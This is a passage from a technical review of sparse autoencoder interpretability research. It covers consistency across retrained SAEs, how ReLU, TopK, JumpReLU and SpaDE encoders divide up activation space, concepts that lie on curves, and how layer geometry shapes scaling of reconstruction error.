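The plane example fails this test. Run A's three directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) produce the same activation. A dictionary also fails whenever a subspace with fewer than $2k$ dimensions contains more decoder directions than it has dimensions. The synthetic features used by Gerasimov and colleagues fail for this reason, since 20 of them lie in a plane.

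The theorem guarantees recovery from a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active in each code. That is 940,800 codes for 16 latents with three active, and more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 samples in a test of the smaller size, and a TopK SAE still recovered the true features with a score of 0.97. The theorem shows that recovery is possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that any real SAE has achieved it.

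Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions that apply only to combinations of latents that actually occur:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- Latents that are active on either of two inputs have directions that are close to right angles, so the length of $Dz$ stays close to the length of $z$.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, and no two always occur together.
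- Within each combination, the values of the latents vary independently enough to tell their directions apart.

If two SAEs meet these conditions, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The error of real SAEs is not close to zero, and TopK SAEs had a mean squared error of 0.166 on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length 1.

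Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well but select different latents. They measured how closely both the dictionaries and the codes agree between retrained SAEs on Pythia-160M. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the two SAEs' sets of active latents, where 1 means the sets are identical.

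| SAE design | Squared error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The ordinary TopK SAEs had about the same decoder agreement as those of Song and colleagues. But the overlap between their active latents was 0.40, which means only about 23 of the 40 latents active on each input were the same in both runs. High decoder agreement is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs would describe a particular input in the same way.

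The multi-step encoder gave almost perfect agreement on simple synthetic data, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia, it had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The activations may also violate their other conditions, for example because some concepts nearly always occur together.

### Is consistency a requirement?

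Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. In their view, researchers can divide the same space in several ways and split the resulting categories further.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should instead treat consistency as an essential test of an SAE. If latents change with each run, researchers have to relabel them every time, and others can't replicate an explanation built from them. Steering a model or removing a concept also assumes that the chosen latent represents something definite. When an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't check the descriptions against the data, so recurrence across runs is one of the few assurances they have. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unrealistic, but ask researchers to report a consistency score, preferably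 broken down by how often latents are active.

How much consistency between training runs matters depends on the claim. An experiment can confirm that a latent from a single run steers a model, whether or not another SAE would have found the same latent. But a claim that one host has a concept and another lacks it assumes that each dictionary is reasonably complete. When a third of the latents in one SAE are missing from eight others trained on the same activations, one run per host is not enough to support that claim.

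Two SAEs trained with the same seed and the same data order will agree perfectly, so their consistency proves nothing. The scoring rule can also make SAEs look more consistent. Song and colleagues take the absolute value of each cosine, so runs A and B in the plane example, whose directions are exact opposites, would look identical.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to combine consistency with good reconstruction. They pooled the decoder directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. But some latents moved during training towards directions that reappeared less often, which suggests that those directions can still help with reconstruction.

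## Different autoencoder designs applied to the same activations

It is hard to predict how an SAE's latents will change when it is retrained with the same design, but some effects of changing the design are easier to predict because each kind of encoder limits which activations a latent can respond to. Hindupur and colleagues derive these limits for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU encoders, and test what happens when a network's concepts don't fit those limits.

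### Encoders as projections

An SAE's encoder first calculates a score for each latent, $v = W^{\top}x + b$, and then turns the scores into a code. In ReLU and TopK, the second step picks the allowed code that is closest to the scores:

$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

Mathematicians call this a projection onto the set $S$. The two designs differ only in which codes $S$ allows.

For ReLU, $S$ contains every code with no negative entries. The squared distance is the sum of $(\pi_i - v_i)^2$ over the latents, and the constraint applies to each entry separately, so one can minimise each term on its own. The nearest allowed value to $v_i$ is $v_i$ itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so $\pi_i = \max(v_i, 0)$, which is ReLU.

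TopK also requires that at most $k$ entries are nonzero. Setting a positive score to zero adds $v_i^2$ to the squared distance, so the closest code keeps the $k$ largest positive scores. JumpReLU combines two such steps:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - \theta) + \theta\,H(v - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, and $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Apart from a shift, $H$ is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. The table shows what each design does with the same scores.

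| Scores | ReLU | TopK, $k = 1$ | JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, −0.4) | (0.9, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

### The region where a latent is active

A ReLU latent is active wherever $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A single latent of either kind can therefore exactly match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all others.

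In TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores. Without biases, latent $m$ scores higher than latent $q$ wherever $(w_m - w_q)\cdot x > 0$, a region whose boundary passes through the origin. Combining these comparisons gives regions shaped like pyramids with their tips at the origin. Doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length.

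The designs also differ in how they handle concepts with different numbers of dimensions. Some concepts, such as truth, may need only one direction, while the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders can activate more latents for a concept with more dimensions, but TopK sets the same limit on active latents for every input.

| Design | Region where a latent is active | How concepts must be separable | Latents available per input |
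|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | By a flat boundary | Varies |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | By a flat boundary | Varies |
| TopK | Pyramids from a common point | By angle | At most $k$ |

### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder), which can separate concepts by distance and vary the number of active latents. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and its score depends on how close the activation is to that point:

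$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax is another projection, which picks the closest code whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. A larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser, and SpaDE learns $\lambda$ during training. The loss also includes a penalty, $\sum_i z_i \|x - w_i\|_2^2$, that pulls prototypes towards the activations they respond to.

Suppose three prototypes lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and $\lambda = 1$. An activation at 0.4 has squared distances of 0.16, 0.36 and 6.76, and sparsemax gives the code (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the decoder uses the same three points, the reconstruction is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, which is exact. An activation at 0 has the code (1, 0, 0), so only the first latent is active. The middle latent is active only between 0 and 2.25, whereas a ReLU latent stays active at any distance beyond its boundary. The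 two outer latents also stay active at any distance on their outer sides. Because the code must sum to 1, at least one latent is active on every input.

### Tests that break the assumptions

To test separability, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in two dimensions, 60° apart. The clusters alternated between a distance of 1 and a distance of 3 from the origin. They treated each cluster as a concept and scored latents by

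$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is how often an input that activates a latent belongs to the concept, and recall is how often an input that belongs to the concept activates the latent.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. Each of these latents activates on a half-plane, and the three outer clusters form a triangle that contains the inner ones, so any latent that covers an inner cluster also covers at least one outer cluster. Even the best half-plane would have a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67 on the inner cluster. A latent that covers the inner cluster and two others has an F1 of 0.5. SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 for each of the two clusters.

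TopK scored somewhat poorly on both, even though every cluster was at a different angle, as its design assumes. This may be due to the number of active latents, $k$, which was set to 4 or more. In their densest settings, the TopK SAEs represented the data with just two latents, which served as perpendicular axes. This gave TopK the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, but neither latent corresponded to a cluster.

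The second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of directions, so an SAE with $k = 32$ could do so only for the clusters with 6, 14 and 30 directions. The other designs reached 80% on nearly all the clusters in most settings. At one setting, SpaDE's number of active latents almost exactly matched the number of directions in each cluster. A batch version of TopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, might avoid the problem, but Hindupur and colleagues did not test it.

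They then trained the four designs on two real networks. One was a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents scored 1, while ReLU's and JumpReLU's scores were lower and peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The other network was DINOv2, a vision model, given photographs from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE scored highest for every class and scored 1 for four of them, including tench (a fish) and French horn.

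The grammar test was, if anything, biased against SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues chose the best settings for the other designs but reused SpaDE's from the synthetic experiments. However, the concepts in the grammar and vision tests suited SpaDE because they never occur together. Each word has one part of speech, and each photograph in the set has one class. The vision SAEs were also very small, with 200 latents. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and they warn that it can split one concept into overly specialised latents.

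### Covering a circle with directions or with points

Some concepts have a range of values and form a curve in activation space, so one latent per concept is not a sensible goal for them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can cover such a curve. It can use a small group of directions whose span contains the whole curve, or points placed along the curve.

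Suppose the day of the week is an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1, so the activation is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The circle lies in a plane, so Bhalla and colleagues count two directions as enough. Because the codes have no negative entries, two perpendicular directions can reconstruct the whole circle only with a suitable decoder bias. With a bias of (−1, −1), the code $(1 + \cos\theta,\ 1 + \sin\theta)$ is never negative and reconstructs every point exactly. Without a bias, two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of the circle, but three directions 120° apart reach all of it. In both cases, the code for the full circle determines the day, but the autoencoder need not have a latent for Tuesday.

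With points, the SAE reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of nearby points. Seven evenly spaced points give each day its own latent, which is active only between the two neighbouring days. A weighted average of two neighbouring points lies on the straight line between them, so the reconstruction falls inside the circle by up to $1 - \cos(\pi/7)$, or about 10%, of the radius.

Points work less well when concepts occur together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a day vector and a month vector, which lie on circles in perpendicular planes. A directions design needs three latents for each circle, or six in total, and the contributions of the three day latents sum to the day vector alone. In a points design, the code must sum to 1, so each point has to represent a day and a month together. Covering every combination of seven days and twelve months takes 84 points, none of which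 lies on the day circle, because each also includes a month vector of length 1. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE, a design based on points, explained about 62% of the variance in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 84% to 96% for five designs based on directions. Combinations of concepts may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this.

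### How trained SAEs divide up a curve

A design based on directions can still cover a curve piece by piece, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. If it has more latents than it needs, different latents can cover different stretches of the curve. In the cleanest form of tiling, which they call shattering, almost every stretch has its own latent. In the other form, dilution, several overlapping latents cover each stretch.

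The test used sums of four shapes drawn from a set of 48, which included circles, spheres and helices. It measured how well each shape could be reconstructed from only the few latents with the most useful directions for that shape. TopK SAEs did best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, the representation became diluted. The test involved little superposition, since the 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total and the activations had 128.

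The Llama experiments covered nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, days and years, using SAEs of five designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). Reconstruction of a concept kept improving with more latents and levelled off only when there were many more latents than dimensions occupied by the concept. On average, the SAEs therefore did not find a compact group of directions. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

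Bhalla and colleagues also mapped which latent was most active at each point in the space around the days-of-the-week curve. TopK divided the space by angle, while ReLU divided it with flat boundaries, as the projection account predicts.

They then compared the designs using optimal transport, which matches the items in two collections so that the total mismatch between pairs is as small as possible. Decoder directions aligned only weakly across designs, and codes on random text aligned only slightly better. But when they compared only inputs that varied along one concept, the codes aligned strongly. They concluded that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even though their individual latents differ.

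This agreement is partly expected. An SAE that reconstructs activations well can't give the same code to two very different activations, so its codes have to preserve much of the curve's shape. Comparing codes for two unrelated circular concepts, such as days and months, would show how much of the alignment comes from the shape alone.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over several latents, one has to find the group. Similar decoder directions are a poor guide. The directions that span a plane can be perpendicular, and latents for opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which describes which latents are active together. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, the model is

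$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, given the state of all the others, as happens when they jointly span a curve. It is negative if they tend to exclude each other, as happens when each covers one stretch of the curve. A large coupling of either sign can therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same concept.

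Bhalla and colleagues tested this on three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but decoder cosines and correlated activations did not. The test covered only nine latents, though the method also found groups for colours, temperature and political bias without labels. Bhalla and colleagues call the method an unreliable workaround because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

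### Concepts that no single latent matches

Groups of latents can also describe concepts that don't form a curve. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs $C$. They ask when a ReLU SAE could pick out exactly that set, either with one latent or with several that are all active at once. Let $D$ be all the other inputs, and let $\mathrm{Conv}$ be the convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set and every straight line between its points. The conditions are

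$$\text{one latent:}\quad \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

$$\text{several latents:}\quad \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

A bar over a set means that its boundary points are included. A single latent must separate all of $D$ from $C$ with one flat boundary. When there are several latents, each can exclude a different part of $D$, so it is enough that no other inputs lie within the hull of $C$.

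The inner clusters from the separability test fail the first condition but meet the second. Take the one centred at (1, 0), and suppose two latents are active in these regions:

| Active latents | Region | Clusters covered | F1 for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $y < 0.5x + 0.3$ | The target and two others | 0.5 |
| Second | $y > -0.5x - 0.3$ | The target and two others | 0.5 |
| Both | Between the two boundaries | Only the target | About 1 |

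Each latent on its own looks like a mixture of three unrelated concepts, but together the latents identify one concept almost perfectly. Similarly, the ReLU autoencoder's low scores in the separability test mean that no single latent matched the inner cluster, though a pair of latents could have.

In a similar synthetic test by Zhang and colleagues, combining seven latents raised a ReLU autoencoder's F1 score on a surrounded cluster from 0.405 to 0.887. Combining three latents raised a TopK autoencoder's score from 0.441 to 0.958. Both results are the best from ten seeds. On photographs, combining five ReLU latents raised the score for tench from 0.446 to 0.768, but on one-star Yelp reviews, combining three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

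Across 15 real-data concepts (ten image classes and five star ratings), ReLU's best score came from several latents for 13 concepts. But for 12 of the 15, the highest score from either design came from a single TopK latent. A TopK latent's region has several boundaries because the region depends on which other latents outrank that latent. The same concept can therefore need several latents in one design but only one in another.

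Requiring every latent in a group to be active doesn't work for every concept. The half-spaces where the latents are active intersect in a convex region, so the group can't include a ring without also including its middle. The requirement also fails when each latent covers a different part of a concept. If each day of the week has its own latent, requiring all seven to be active would exclude every day. Zhang and colleagues observed a milder version of this in very sparse SAEs, where adding latents usually lowered the score because each covered a different part of the concept.

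### The same labels from different latents

One SAE represents the circle of days with three directions, while another uses seven latents, one for each day. Either code identifies the exact day, but one-to-one matching leaves at least four of the seven day latents without a partner. A researcher who counted unmatched latents would wrongly conclude that the first SAE lacks most of the days.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same sentence properties can be recovered from different autoencoder designs. The researchers generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several designs, including ReLU, TopK and SpaDE, on activations from Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. For every design, simple classifiers could recover all four properties almost perfectly when given all the latents together. But each property was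 spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten to reach its best performance.

The designs differed more when Mueller and colleagues considered only the latent that correlated best with each property. TopK and a design trained on the differences between pairs of sentences both scored well on this measure. The ranking of designs therefore depends partly on whether one looks for a concept in one latent or in the whole code. But four properties of artificial sentences are an easy case, and some codes might not preserve rarer concepts.

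An SAE can also have a latent that stays inactive on inputs where one would expect it to activate. Zhang and colleagues examined public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of tokens. In one TopK SAE, the latent for "s" did not activate on 682 tokens that start with that letter. On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead. In such cases, the letter's latent in TopK SAEs usually still had a positive score, but other latents scored higher, so the limit of $k$ excluded it from the code.

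An SAE's latents can partly detect a concept that was absent from its training data. When Zhang and colleagues left tench (a kind of fish) out of the training photographs, combinations of latents learned from the other classes still partly detected it.

The choice of design also affects comparisons between hosts. With ReLU or TopK, hosts A and B can share a code exactly even when their activations differ by an invertible linear map $M$. SpaDE depends on the distances between activations and prototypes, which $M$ can change. If $M$ stretches some directions more than others, an activation's nearest prototype may be different in host B, and there may be no SpaDE encoder that gives the same code. Two hosts could therefore appear to have the same concepts when researchers use ReLU and different ones when they use SpaDE.

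When a latent appears in one network's SAE but not in the other's, researchers could train two simple classifiers to detect the latent's concept and help locate the cause. One would use the second network's raw activations, and the other would use the activations of all its SAE's latents. If both detect the concept, the SAE represents it but spreads it over several latents. If only the first does, the SAE has lost it. If neither does, the network may lack the concept or may represent it in a way that a simple classifier can't read.

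## Activations that are harder to reconstruct

How well an SAE fits activations depends on the activations themselves as well as on the SAE's design. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs of one design on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, with 32 active per token on average. The SAEs explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 5, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25.

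Closing these seemingly small differences takes many more latents. At layer 15, doubling the number of latents raised explained variance from 68.1% to 70.3%, and doubling it again raised it to 72.0%. An SAE at layer 15 would therefore need between two and four times as many latents to fit as well as the one at layer 5.

In these experiments, the fit depended more on the host network than on the SAE design. At the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, an SAE explained 74.3% of the variance, about 6 points more than an SAE of the same size at layer 15 of the similarly sized Llama. Koriagin and colleagues used plain TopK for Qwen and a batch version for Llama, but the two designs scored almost the same when they tried both on Llama. The fit also depends on the type of text, so comparing two hosts requires the same text for both. With half as much training, SAEs at layer 15 of Llama explained 68.0% of the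 variance on web text, 66.7% on mathematical text and 71.6% on Python code.

### How error falls as the dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error follows a scaling law:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active on an input. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, and $\alpha$ sets how fast. The second term, $B$, is a floor that extra latents don't lower.

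They fitted this law at one layer of a GPT-4 model, five sixths of the way through the network, and found $\alpha = 0.181$ for $k = 50$. Doubling the number of latents multiplies the first term by $2^{-0.181}$, or about 0.88. Halving the term takes about 46 times as many latents.

Ignoring the floor makes $\alpha$ look smaller than it is. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.181, the first term is 0.10 and the floor is 0.05, so the total error is 0.150. Doubling the dictionary lowers the total to 0.138. Fitting these two errors without a floor would give an estimate of 0.12 for $\alpha$.

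*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how the law varies between layers. It used 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so the main analysis omits it. The resulting $\alpha$ varied widely. Among three layers of the 2B model, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.12, so doubling the dictionary would lower the error by 15% at one layer and 8% at another.

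### Measuring dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues suspected that the difference comes from the shape of the activations. They describe the activations at each layer as a surface and focus on its intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which activations can vary locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when rolled up in three-dimensional space. Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from flat.

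The estimates of intrinsic dimension came from comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the second neighbour is only slightly farther away than the first when $d$ is large. For evenly spread points, the median ratio of the two distances is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension and about 1.035 in twenty. The estimates were about 15 to 26 at the six layers that had SAEs in the most sizes, although the activations have 2,304 or 3,584 dimensions.

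The curvature score is the average increase in the share of variance outside a flat fit when the fit is made to each activation's 200 nearest neighbours instead of its 30 nearest. The fit uses the few directions that capture most of the neighbours' variance, about as many as the intrinsic dimension. On a curved surface, the share outside those directions grows because the larger neighbourhood bends farther away from the flat fit. On a circle, for example, doubling the length of a short arc roughly quadruples the share outside its tangent line.

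The score may also reflect things other than curvature. Twenty directions can always capture at least two thirds of the variance of 30 points, but they may capture as little as a tenth of the variance of 200. A flat cloud of activations that spreads thinly in hundreds of other directions could therefore get a high score. Another measure, how much the best-fitting plane turns between neighbouring activations, had a correlation of 0.98 with the curvature score across layers, but noise would raise that measure too.

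### Can geometry predict the fit better than depth?

The curvature score alone accounted for 93% of the variation in $\alpha$ between the layers of the 9B model and 98% in the 2B model. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 81% and 88%. Layers with higher curvature had a lower $\alpha$, so adding latents improved their reconstruction less. A curvature-based formula fitted only to the 2B model also accounted for 92% of the variation in the 9B model.

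Dimension and curvature both change gradually through the network, so they could predict $\alpha$ only because they follow depth. To check this, Zaher and colleagues also predicted $\alpha$ from depth alone, using curves of varying flexibility. They tested each method on a block of consecutive layers, a quarter of the total at a time, after fitting it to the other layers. They excluded the layers next to each block from the fit because neighbouring layers are very similar. The table shows the share of variation each method accounted for, using a slightly different estimate of $\alpha$. A negative score is worse than always predicting the average.

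| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out layers | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Depth fits $\alpha$ very well when all the layers are available but fails to predict it on held-out blocks, while dimension and curvature together predict it well there. The test favours geometry because Zaher and colleagues measured geometry at the held-out layers, whereas a depth curve is fitted only to the other layers. Another property measured at each layer, such as how evenly the variance is spread over directions, might predict $\alpha$ just as well.

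The 68 layers also provide less evidence than 68 independent measurements would, because the values of $\alpha$ at adjacent layers are strongly correlated (0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model). To allow for this, Zaher and colleagues shifted the sequence of $\alpha$ values along the layers and recalculated its agreement with the geometry. In both models, the agreement was stronger for the original sequence than for any shifted one. The p-values were 0.038 for the 2B model and 0.024 for the 9B model, the lowest this test could give.

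### Why a sum of directions misses a bend

Suppose activations lie on the curve $(x,\ x^2/2)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. One latent with the decoder direction (1, 0) can reconstruct $(x, 0)$ but not the curve's bend, which leaves an error of $x^2/2$. The error is 0.02 at $x = 0.2$ and 0.08 at $x = 0.4$, so doubling $x$ quadruples it. A second latent with the direction (0, 1) can remove this error, but it uses another of the $k$ active latents.

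This curve needs only one extra direction for its bend, but a surface with more dimensions can bend in many more. A surface of intrinsic dimension $d$ needs $d$ directions for its flat part and up to $d(d+1)/2$ more for its bends, for a total of up to 27 when $d = 6$ and 230 when $d = 20$. An SAE with 50 active latents could therefore reconstruct any bend of this kind in the six-dimensional surface, but not necessarily in the twenty-dimensional one.

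A larger dictionary helps by dividing the surface into smaller patches, each with its own latents. If each patch is half as wide, the gap falls to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. But halving the width in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many patches. As a rough estimate, the squared error therefore falls as

$$n^{-4/d}$$

For $d = 20$, the exponent is 0.2, close to the value that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. Doubling the curvature doubles every gap and quadruples the squared error at a given size, but it doesn't change the exponent, so how fast the error falls depends on the dimension rather than the curvature.

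This estimate falls towards zero as the SAE gains latents. An unlimited dictionary could have a separate direction for every activation, as in the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described. Zaher and colleagues therefore can't be strictly right when they argue that, for a fixed small $k$, part of the error caused by curvature would remain however many latents the SAE had. In their conclusion, they claim only that extra latents reduce this error slowly at the sizes people can train.

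Activations without curvature can also be hard to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, which is flat but varies equally in every direction. The exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowered the error by about 3% for the noise and 16% for GPT-2.

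### Varying dimension and curvature separately

In Gemma, layers with a high intrinsic dimension also tend to have high curvature, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. They started with flat surfaces of 4 to 16 dimensions and bent all but 13 of them by adding random waves, whose height they chose independently of each surface's dimension.

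They trained TopK SAEs on each surface, with 32 active latents and five dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096. The main analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 latents can span both the flat part and the bends of surfaces with fewer dimensions. They measured how quickly reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

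| Share of variation accounted for | Rate of improvement | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Dimension mainly determined the rate, and curvature mainly determined the remaining error. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. These results are the most direct evidence that geometry affects the fit, because Zaher and colleagues set the curvature rather than estimating it. They also stopped training by the same rule at every dictionary size. But the results don't establish that the error has a true floor, since the patch estimate predicts the same pattern without one.

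The experiment suggests why curvature predicted $\alpha$ so well in Gemma, even though it hardly affected the rate on artificial surfaces. The Gemma analysis ignored the floor, which is the error that extra latents barely reduce, and a high floor makes $\alpha$ look smaller. At the three 2B layers with enough SAE sizes to fit a floor, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor in the formula and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. So the three layers may have had nearly the same underlying rate but different floors.

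### What the Gemma results leave open

Only six layers, three in each model, had enough SAE sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. Unrelated rankings would match in both models about once in 36 times, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

Unequal training may also have produced part of the apparent floor, because undertraining the largest SAEs makes the error level off early. Gemma Scope's SAEs with 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million latents trained on 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the largest ones would have needed about 60 billion to train as fully as the smallest. When Koriagin and colleagues doubled the training budget, explained variance rose from 71.1% to 72.0% for dictionaries with 128,000 latents, but only from 65.2% to 65.3% for those with 16,000.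 At the first two layers of the 9B model, the larger SAEs had a higher error than the smaller ones at $k = 50$.

The SAEs for all layers in Gemma Scope have the same training schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why the layers differ, although some may need longer training than others. The results also come from one family of transformers and one SAE design, so they don't show whether geometry explains differences between architectures.

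Zaher and colleagues did not test whether the layers represent the same concepts. If most features persist from layer to layer, as Balagansky and colleagues found with the same SAEs, the fit can change a great deal between layers that share many concepts. This is uncertain because the SAEs share a seed, and because nobody has checked whether the shared latents account for a similar part of the error at each layer.

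### When curves use up latents

Feature manifolds can also change which concepts an SAE learns. A feature manifold is a curved or multi-dimensional set of activations that represents one concept with a range of values, such as the months of the year. An SAE can reduce its loss by using more latents to cover a common manifold in finer detail, but this leaves fewer latents for rare concepts.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

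$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on that feature when it is present. An ordinary feature with a single direction needs one latent, and more don't help. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the SAE adds latents.

Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of inputs and its loss is $n^{-1/2}$ with $n$ latents. A rare concept is present on one input in 100,000, and a single latent would lower its loss from 1 to 0, ignoring the sparsity penalty. Adding a latent for the manifold lowers the average loss by about $0.1 \times 0.5 \times n^{-3/2}$, while adding one for the rare concept lowers it by 0.00001. The manifold therefore receives about 290 latents before the rare concept receives one.

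The general result depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$th most common feature be proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and let the loss on every feature be proportional to $n^{-b}$. The best allocation gives each extra latent the same benefit wherever it goes, which leads to

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+a)/(1+b)}$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, adding latents to cover a manifold soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to $N$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the SAE keeps adding latents to common manifolds, and the number of features grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. For $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about five times as many features.

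A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and $b$ was much smaller than $a$. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features. The simulation simplifies by assuming that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that each latent belongs to one feature.

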